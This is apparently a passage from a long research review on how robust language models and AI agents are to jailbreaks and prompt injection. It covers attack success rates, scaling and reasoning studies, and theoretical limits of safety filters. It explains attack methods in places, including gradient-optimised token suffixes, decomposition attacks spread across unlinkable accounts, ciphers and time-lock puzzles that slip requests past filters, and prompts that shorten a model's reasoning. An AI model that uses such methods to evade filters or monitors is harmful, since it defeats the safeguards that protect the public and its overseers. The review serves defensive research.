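| Model | Type of agent or test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
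| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, without added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The same model can be very secure in one setting and weak in another. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack as a coding agent but usually failed eventually when it used a screen. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8. It also beat Mythos 5's 2.6%, which Anthropic had described as the best result seen on that test.

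The number of attempts matters as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 attempts would be about 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that some test cases resist almost any number of attempts while others fail quickly. An attacker who can choose the target would concentrate on those that fail quickly.

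The 0% for Opus 5's browser agent is the most encouraging figure, but it doesn't prove the agent is immune. By the statistical rule FAR.AI used for its jailbreak costs, no failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. A better attack might still succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

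### How much generality an agent needs

CaMeL gets its guarantee by giving up some generality. It doesn't let untrusted text choose the agent's next step, but some tasks require that. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests. The planning model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the e-mail. If the system let e-mails determine the steps, an attacker's e-mail could do so too. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes tasks with helpful instructions from third parties and plans that must change along the way. Defences that ignore all outside instructions will do badly on such tasks.

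Defenders of restricted agents can argue that many useful agents have little need for the abilities that restrictions remove. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a much simpler restriction than CaMeL, in which the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted text and could use only those. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. Many of the users' tasks only required reading information, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack in just 17% of the test cases.

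That 17% depends on the tasks the researchers chose. An agent that summarises e-mail never has to send any, so the restriction barely affects it. An agent that works through a list of software bugs has to read other people's reports, decide what to do next and change code, so it may need most of the freedom that CaMeL removes.

Better models should reduce some of this loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their multi-agent version of CaMeL lost less with more capable models, and only a modest amount with the strongest. A stronger model can plan for more situations before it sees any data, but it still can't plan steps that appear only in the untrusted text. Developers of agents for tasks that depend on such steps have to rely on training, filters or a person who approves each risky action.

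## Larger models and longer reasoning

More capable models lose less usefulness when CaMeL restricts them. If greater capability also made models harder to attack, robustness would improve without special effort as developers built better models. On AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injections better than Opus 4.8. Researchers have studied two ways of adding capability: making a model larger and letting it reason for longer before it answers.

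### Size without defensive training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of open-weight models. The Pythia models share a design and training data, so they are well suited to isolating the effect of size. The versions tested had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The newer, more capable Qwen2.5 models tested had 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

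Six of the tests used classification, because a program can check whether a label is wrong. Models had to detect spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer. A seventh test measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

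In the main tests, the attacker added a few tokens to the end of the prompt. The simplest attack tried random tokens until some worked. The strongest, called GCG, used the model's gradients to improve a string of ten tokens step by step. An attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly without it, so ordinary mistakes did not make weak models look less robust.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on word comparison. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, except on harmful requests, where robustness rose steadily with size. But those chat models had already received safety training,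 so size alone may not explain the trend.

### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some accuracy.

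Larger models needed fewer training rounds to become as robust as smaller ones, but they used more computation in total because each round required much more. Models that were more robust at the start remained so, but the gap did not grow.

The advantage of size was clearest when the attack moved to a different part of the prompt. All the training attacks had put their tokens at the end. When GCG put its ten tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Larger models could therefore apply what they had learned to a slightly different attack, but no model resisted reliably when GCG put the tokens at the beginning.

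### What a doubling of compute buys

One of the graphs in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares the costs of attack and defence on the spam task. The horizontal axis is D, the computing power the developer spends on adversarial training. The vertical axis is A, the computing power an attacker needs per message to succeed 2% of the time. Both are measured as a share of the computation used to train the model originally. The axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

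A = c × D^s,

where c is a constant for each model. If the developer doubles D, the attacker has to multiply A by 2^s to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker's cost would double too, and neither side would gain. The slope was below 1 for every model size tested.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. Each time the developer doubles the training, the attacker needs about 1.41 times as much computing power to keep succeeding on 2% of messages. After ten doublings, the developer is doing 1,024 times as much training as at the start, and the attacker needs 32 times as much computing power. If the attacker had also doubled each time, it would now succeed on more than 2% of messages, so in this sense the attacker gains more from each doubling.

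The constant c also matters. It tended to be higher for larger models, which took relatively more computation to attack after the same relative amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more computation than defending them. But this extrapolates far beyond the largest model on the graph, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the slopes were worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. The graph also compares the computation needed to attack with a single message to the computation needed for training, which the developer does only once. This overstates the relative computation needed for defence, unless an attacker can reuse one jailbreak many times.

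### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them without retraining it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

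Many of the tests combined a maths problem with a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in the block, and wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the block with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. Another used a language model that could try up to 25 times and learned from its failures.

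| Task | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with a block of text to ignore | Attack success usually fell towards zero |
| Questions answered from a web page containing injections | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests reworded by an adaptive attacker | Little or no improvement |
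| Images altered to cause a wrong label | Some improvement, but many attacks still worked |

In some of the maths tests, a little extra reasoning initially helped the attacker. A model that barely reasons may be unable to follow the attacker's instruction to give seven times the correct answer. With more reasoning it could do so, and with still more it ignored the instruction.

People could still break the models at every level of reasoning. Forty testers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement was uneven, as they needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between. More search similarly reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them.

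### Why ambiguous rules remain a problem

Zaremba and colleagues explain the weak results on harmful requests by comparing the model to a judge and its policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but not if the law leaves the case undecided.

One example from Zaremba and colleagues concerns plagiarism. The model refuses to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but it describes some common methods when asked how people did this in the past. The automated grader counted that answer as harmful, although the researchers saw nothing in it that clearly broke the rules. Longer reasoning could help the model notice that both questions call for much the same information. But if the policy forbids helping with plagiarism and allows people to discuss it, longer reasoning may not reveal which rule takes priority.

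The adaptive attacker exploited this ambiguity by removing any sign of bad intent from a request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute its success to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy rather than to a lack of robustness. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but the attacker still gets the information. Someone has to write a more precise policy, but even that would not settle dual-use questions.

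In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same division in 12 open-weight reasoning models. They made each model stop reasoning at a set length, or added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Increasing QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens raised the share of injected instructions it ignored from about 35% to about 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt from about 60% to about 80%. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every length.

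### When the model misreads the input

Reasoning helped little with images altered to fool a Google model, and ambiguity doesn't explain why. Of these images, 46% also fooled a version of o1 that could read images, and 39% still did with the most reasoning tested.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning helps only if a model can already interpret the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. They compared three versions of an image-reading model that had received no adversarial training, some, or a lot. Each had to describe a picture and ignore the text in it, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model produce a chosen sentence. Adding an explicit warning about the text made the most robust version much less likely to produce the sentence. The attack succeeded against the undefended version despite the warning.

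They then tested longer reasoning on a newer model. It helped little until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, after which it helped significantly. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model concluded that the snout was absent and answered incorrectly, while the trained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. Reasoning can't correct a mistake if every step relies on the same misreading of the picture, much as KataGo's search relied on a network that misjudged circular groups.

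### Reasoning as a target

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to fool, though it worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model reasoned longest than on typical inputs. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might be able to cause this deliberately.

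Longer reasoning also creates a risk when attackers can read it, as they can with open-weight models. Each additional token raises the chance of revealing something harmful, as each additional attempt raises the chance that an attack succeeds. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

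Wu and colleagues tested this by checking the reasoning for harmful content, whatever the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. How much harmful content in the reasoning matters depends on the attack. A secret password is leaked as soon as it appears in readable reasoning, but an injected instruction can appear there without the model following it. If the model can use tools while it reasons, hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger, because the model may act on the injection before it answers.

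### Capability scores and attack success

The controlled experiments used fairly small models or artificial tasks. For leading models, the best evidence comes from large public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran, in which nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. Turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini.

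In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared robustness to attacks from this competition with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but a model's GPQA score would be little help in predicting how easily it could be attacked.

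A newer competition, which the institute also supported, gave almost the same result. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success across 13 models (R² of about 0.10). With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models and had the highest attack success rate.

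*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a much stronger relationship when language models do the attacking. More capable attackers succeeded more often and more capable targets resisted better, so success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. Four early Llama models were more robust than their capability predicted. The paper forecasts that a human attacker of fixed skill will succeed less often as models improve. But it represents that attacker by a score of 89.8% on a knowledge test, which is a crude measure of skill at jailbreaking, and real attackers can use the new models too.

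### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, and the later one required the expert to develop a new jailbreak. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the time increased about fortyfold, a far larger change than the differences associated with capability in the competition.

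The UK AI Security Institute attributes such differences mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into safeguards. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't keep up. For example, a user and a model might communicate in a code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

One model that Davies describes took hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only minutes for other harms, and FAR.AI found a similar gap in Grok 4.5. General capability can't explain these gaps, because each is within a single model. Biology's clearer boundaries may explain part of the difference, but companies had also invested more in preventing biological misuse.

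### Capability or investment

These results may mean that capability makes defensive training more effective. In the classifier experiments, larger models needed fewer examples and coped better when the attack changed. In the image experiments, reasoning helped once a model already had some robustness. Alternatively, the gains may come from investment in safeguards, and more capable models may be more robust only because the companies with the best models can also afford the best defences.

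The low R² doesn't rule out the first reading. If capability helps only in combination with defensive training, a capable model with poor safeguards will still be easy to attack, and capability will correlate only weakly with robustness across companies. But among models now in use, investment explains more of the known differences. It also explains why protection is uneven within a single model, which capability alone cannot explain.

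Comparing one generation of models with the next rarely separates the effect of greater capability from that of better robustness training, because developers usually improve both at once. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had substantial robustness training but no training on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in general capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on such attacks.

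A better experiment would take models of several sizes trained on the same data and give each size no defensive training, a little, or a lot. Equally skilled attackers with equal budgets would attack every version without knowing which it was. If capability makes defensive training work better, the same training should increase the effort needed to break a large model more than it does for a small one. If robustness depends only on the amount of defensive training, the increase should be about the same at every size, and the untrained models should all be easy to break.

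The researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same training. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more computation, so giving every model the same number of examples would favour the large ones, while equal computation would favour the small ones. Howe and colleagues came close to this experiment with classifiers and short strings of tokens. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for leading chat models attacked by people who can write whatever they like. Outsiders would struggle to run one because they can't obtain the same closed model with and without its defensive training.

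## Why the gains did not carry over

Researchers and companies have worked on defences in all seven cases, with very different results. The table compares them on five conditions that make a robustness problem easier to work on, and gives the best result for each case.

| Case | Is failure defined? | Is the attacker bounded? | Is there a strong attack search? | Can correct behaviour be told from harmful? | Is the test repeatable? | Best result |
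|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Yes, a wrong label | Yes, 8/255 per value | Yes, automated | Mostly | Yes | 73.71% accuracy under attack |
| Mathematical guarantees | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes for aircraft encounters, poorly for text | Yes | Proofs that cover every input in a range, for small networks |
| Go programs | Yes, a loss | Yes, legal moves | Yes, but expensive | Yes, by the rules | Yes | Known attacks mostly fail, but new ones win |
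| Refusal training | No, a judge decides | No | No, people do better | Partly | Partly | Strong against familiar attacks, weak against people |
| Filters | Partly | No | Partly | Fairly well in biology, badly in hacking | Partly | Two leading models withstood 1,500 combined attacks |
| AI agents | Often, by a program | Not in what they write | Partly | More easily for actions than for text | Yes, in simulations | No successful attack in 629 test cases with CaMeL |
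| Larger models and longer reasoning | In some tests | In some tests | Partly | Only where the rules are clear | Partly | Attack success near zero on some tasks with clear rules |

Image classifiers meet nearly all the conditions, while refusal training fully meets none. A researcher who improves robust accuracy by a point on the image leaderboard can prove it, and others can build on the same network. A person may still be able to jailbreak a language model within 20 minutes even if it scored perfectly in its developers' tests, as happened with Cygnet.

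Go is an exception to this pattern. It meets all five conditions, yet new attackers beat all three defences that researchers tried. Go's exact rules let researchers see whether a defence worked, but they don't supply the attacks a program needs to train on.

Gains have carried over best where developers limited something other than the input. Filters have given the best protection so far on models that the public can use, even though attackers can write anything and someone still has to judge the answers. The filters' developers couldn't limit what people type, so they concentrated on stopping attackers who need detailed, correct answers to most of a long list of questions. CaMeL limits an agent's actions instead of the text it reads.

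Testing methods have carried over better than defences. Adaptive attacks exposed weak language defences much as they had weak image defences, and FAR.AI, like RobustBench, runs the same attacks on every model it tests. Adversarial training has carried over badly because it protects mainly against attacks like those in training, and nobody knows how to generate everything people might write.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

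Rando and colleagues presented the pessimistic view in a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They argue that a decade of work on images produced little, even though the problems were simple, and that language models make every stage of the work harder. Two of them worked on the earlier research. Carlini helped break defensive distillation, and Tramèr studied the trade-offs between different image attacks.

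Defining the problem is harder for general AI systems because so many things could count as an attack. If someone asks a model to repeat a harmful text they just pasted in, the output is harmful but the person has learned nothing. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases. They also have to consider attackers who can retrain the model. Research on image classifiers excludes these attackers, since they could train the classifier to be wrong. But retraining an open-weight language model is a realistic attack, because the attacker wants the model's dangerous knowledge and doesn't mind damaging its other abilities.

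Rando and colleagues find the same change in machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned. It used to mean removing the influence of a particular training example, and exact methods exist for that. Developers of language models now want to remove a whole topic, such as biological weapons, while keeping the related biology, but nobody can specify exactly where the topic ends.

Language models are harder to make robust than image classifiers because developers need strong attacks to train against, and these are harder to generate for text. On images, a program can follow the gradient of a loss that measures exactly what the attacker wants. No formula measures how harmful an answer is in the same way, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Researchers often search instead for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", which is only loosely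 related to whether the rest is harmful. The best attacks still tend to come from people, who are too slow and expensive to produce enough of them for a training run.

Mistakes by automated judges make evaluation less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human reviewers on 6,642 labelled answers from four open-weight models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. They would do better in ordinary use, because the sample contains only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But researchers count answers marked as harmful as successful attacks, so errors among them directly distort the results.

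Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. One of the attacks in that comparison, Best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten over 10,000 attempts, and the attack will count as a success even if the model never gave harmful help.

The judge's mistakes can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a filter built like the judge will block the answers the judge would have flagged and let through those the judge would have missed. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score whether or not it stops harmful answers. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

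### Why a forbidden answer has no natural bound

Rando and colleagues mainly contrast attacks by what they have to preserve. An altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat, so researchers have a reason to limit the change, even if 8/255 is a crude limit.

Instructions for making a nerve agent are forbidden whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt. Researchers could set one, such as 50 added words, but a criminal would have no reason to follow it.

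Without a limit on what an attacker may change, researchers also lose a useful check on their own tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes how this check works on images. If the limit is removed, an attacker can replace the picture with a different one, so every defence should fail. If a defence seems to survive, the attack must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt and no special defence. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust, and researchers have no easy way to tell whether the attack was at fault.

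Prompt injection is a mixed case. The right action depends on the user's request, but the attacker's text can be anything. Restricting what the system can do has therefore worked better than trying to define what counts as a small change to a web page.

Researchers can also limit how much money an attacker spends, as FAR.AI did, but a better attack method may achieve more with the same budget. In contrast, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value applies whatever method the attacker uses.

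### Real problems and toy ones

One reply to Rando and colleagues is that results look worse because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. The limit on pixel changes was always artificial. Researchers could have set similar limits for text, such as letting attackers add only a fixed number of words before each request, but most preferred to study attackers who can write anything.

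This is a fair explanation of why the numbers look bad, and making a jailbreak take a criminal weeks is more useful to the public than raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another point. Rando and colleagues accept that work on vaguely defined problems is valuable when the danger is clear and immediate. They criticize its use in research meant to explain robustness, which needs a problem defined precisely enough to show whether a method helped.

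They also argue that researchers who can't make progress on a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one. The record on filters is evidence against this. A toy problem isn't always easier than the real one, and classifying images has a difficulty that blocking weapons instructions lacks.

### Preventing an answer in every context

An image classifier has to recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it. A safeguard against explosives might be simpler, because it only has to keep a model from giving instructions for making them, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms and that people can get it in harmless-looking pieces. They are also sceptical of defences that look for signs of harm in a model's activations, because similar detectors for adversarial images failed once attackers adapted to them.

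Redwood's project supports their caution. It had only one forbidden behaviour, and a person with the right tool still got a description of exploding eyes past the classifier. But the simpler goal does give developers an advantage, because a filter can block everything near the forbidden topic and lose only some harmless answers. An image classifier has no such option, since every wrong label is a mistake. Developers have accepted the loss of harmless answers in much of biology, but they can't accept it in programming.

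### When fewer failures are enough

Companies may not need perfect defences if they can make misuse rare. Newer models are harder to attack, and several imperfect safeguards together stop more attacks than one does. Rando and colleagues accept that average performance may be improving, but say worst-case robustness has barely changed. They also worry that outsiders can't properly test safeguards that are complicated and secret.

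How much a lower failure rate is worth depends on what a failure costs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a simple lower limit:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output, and λ is the least damage such an output does. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker and one attack in ten succeeds. If each success causes $1,000 of damage, the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent per use, which a company could easily tolerate. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 per use, even though the failure rate is the same. Reducing the failure rate always helps, but for the worst harms it has to fall so far that ordinary averages are no longer a useful guide.

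The title of Rando and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, now looks too strong. Schwinn and colleagues had already cited a version of it in February 2025, before most of the work on filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports large differences between models, which show that some companies have since made attacks harder. But experts can still jailbreak the best-protected models, so nobody has removed the underlying weakness.

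### Gleave's change of mind

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he now thinks defenders have the advantage against people who want long, detailed help with harmful tasks.

His main reason is that such an attacker needs much more than a wrong label. An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the output changes from one class to another. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the goal and work towards it coherently for thousands of tokens without refusing or being flagged by a monitor.

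Repetition usually favours attackers, because they need only one success. Here it can favour the defender, because the attacker needs many.

A long project is also hard to disguise. A person can reword a single chemistry question to sound innocent, but doing this for a whole manufacturing plan is much harder, especially once they ask how to keep the exhaust fumes from attracting the police. They could split the project across many conversations, but then they would lose much of the benefit of a model that can keep track of a large project.

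Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can exploit a jailbreak quietly for a while, but heavy use is likely to expose it. The company can then retrain a filter quickly and cheaply, whereas retraining the main model is slow.

Several defences together are less reliable than they may seem, because they tend to miss the same attacks. Gleave thinks any one good layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, and that each further layer adds less. He thinks account bans are currently weak. Anthropic has barred people in China from opening accounts, but he says everyone he knows there has one, and resellers make bans easy to get around.

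His optimism doesn't extend to dual-use requests, to attacks by governments and rich criminal groups that can afford weeks of expert work, or to open-weight models, which run without the company's monitors.

His argument also doesn't apply to prompt injection. A hijacked agent may do all the damage with one payment or one e-mail, so the attacker doesn't need the model's cooperation for long. Even when an attacker needs detailed help, the defender's advantage may not last. Davies stresses that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

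Gleave reaches a different conclusion from Rando and colleagues, but they all accept that a determined expert can still break the best models. Gleave gives more weight to how many people can't break them, which makes sense for a company trying to reduce misuse. Rando and colleagues ask whether anyone knows how to build a model that withstands the best attack, and so far nobody does.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless questions

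An attacker may not need to break any safeguard. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into questions that a model has no reason to refuse. They used a small language model to attack a larger, protected one:

1. The small model breaks a forbidden question into several harmless ones.
2. It sends these to the protected model.
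3. It adds the useful part of each answer to its notes.
4. It uses the notes to write more questions and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.
5. It answers the forbidden question from its notes.

No single answer is harmful, so a test that looks for harmful answers would miss the attack. Glukhov and colleagues instead measured how much the small model had learned, using multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry:

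leakage = p × log(p / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer before the attack, and p is the probability afterwards. Multiplying by p gives more weight to gains that end at a high probability. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts 100 times as much.

With one small model, decomposition attacks had an average leakage of 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an attack in which a model keeps rewriting a jailbreak. The safety filter raised an average of 0.34 alarms per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. In chemistry, the difference in leakage could have been due to chance for that model but was clear for a second small model. Choosing the right answer from a list is far easier than making a weapon, so these results show that information leaks but not how much practical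 help it gives.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a developer can limit the leakage. The simplest method answers a question with probability ε / L and otherwise returns nothing, where L is the most that an answer could leak on average and ε is the permitted amount. If an answer could leak ten times the permitted amount, the model gives it only one time in ten, even to honest users. The limit applies to each question, so total leakage can still grow with the number of questions. The developer also has to know which conclusions are forbidden and what attackers might already believe.

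They prove more generally that any defence with such a limit restricts how much honest users can learn. The loss can be small if honest users and attackers want different information, but it is large when both want the same facts, which is the dual-use problem.

A company can detect misuse better by looking at everything a user asks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that decomposition attacks were much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, but that a defence that tracked each user's questions consistently beat one that judged each question alone.

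Attackers can respond by using several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations. In one, three strangers each ask a harmless question. In the other, one attacker asks the same three questions from three accounts that the company can't link, then combines the answers on another computer. The company sees the same requests in both, so no defence that relies on those requests can tell the two situations apart.

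Sun and colleagues prove that a defence can still work if the attacker never retries and honest users have recognisable, long-lasting accounts, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out. This advantage disappears once the attacker can retry and learn from what gets blocked. They tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

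These rates apply to tasks that Sun and colleagues chose because the tasks divide neatly into permitted requests. The attacker's own model also had to be able to split up the work and combine the answers. Many harmful projects may not divide so neatly, and an amateur may not know which questions to ask. The proof also does not rule out defences that use other information. A company could link accounts more reliably, make new ones expensive or control what people can do with the answers.

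### What a filter can't compute

Filters also face limits from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no fast filter can recognise harmful prompts. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which a person can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. The standard version asks for

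r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The only known way for an outsider to find it is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. Whoever chose the primes can use them to shrink the exponent. With t at one billion and a typical n of about 600 digits, the outsider needs a billion squarings and the creator only a few thousand multiplications.

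The attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent one:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, using the solution as the key.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between possible words. The attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers, and gets a prompt that looks entirely ordinary.
3. The language model works out which choices produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

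An attacker can hide a request in a time-lock puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter doesn't. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter can't tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, so it must let both through or block both.

The third step happens only because Ball and colleagues designed a model to do it. They admit that the model is contrived, but note that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks in cryptography, including the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. People already exploit a milder version of the problem when they jailbreak models using ciphers that the model can decode but a weaker filter can't. Ball and colleagues proved that some models defeat every fast prompt filter, but nobody has shown that ordinary chat models are among them.

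Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The proof requires a specially designed model and a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise from the text. An efficient program can recognise plain instructions for making a bomb, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

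They conclude that developers can't make a model safe using only filters that have no access to its internal workings. That goes further than the theorems, which apply only to some models. The theorem about fast prompt filters does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model itself, though running one would be expensive and developers would have to make sure it was safe too. None of the theorems covers probes that read a model's activations, such as the one in Anthropic's latest filters, though attackers may be able to disguise those activations.

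Amer and colleagues prove a limit on filters that holds even with unlimited computing power. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks the rules. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would do something harmful. For example, a program could run an arbitrary calculation and delete a file only if the calculation ends. To classify every such program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether any given calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

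The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate, so a filter could still be right almost every time. It also doesn't apply to models with a maximum output length, which all real models have. A perfect filter for such a model could in theory be an enormous list of forbidden texts, although no general method exists for compiling one.

A program that watches actions as they happen can avoid the problem, because it can wait until code tries to delete a file and then stop it, instead of predicting whether the code ever will. Amer and colleagues prove that this works perfectly if the developer can list the forbidden actions, see every action and block each one in time. An agent's tool calls can meet these conditions, but a conversation about weapons can't, because the harmful act is giving the person the text, and the filter has to judge the text before they read it.

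## What a general robustness programme would need

To make progress on harms that nobody can define exactly, researchers need tests that measure something definite, attackers strong enough to run them, and defences that work against new attacks. Much also depends on what a model can still do after its defences fail, what companies publish about their safeguards, and how they treat outsiders who break those safeguards.

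### Problems between pixels and weapons

Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether it studies a real danger or tries to explain robustness, so that readers can judge it accordingly. For work meant to explain robustness, they recommend studying formal sub-problems for language models, as researchers did for image classifiers by limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range.

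Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and make more specific proposals. They would use narrower data sets and replace "harmful" with simple stand-ins that a program can check, such as a secret key that the model must not reveal. They also want public leaderboards and want researchers to have special access to companies' closed models.

A complete test built around a hidden key could look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

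| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
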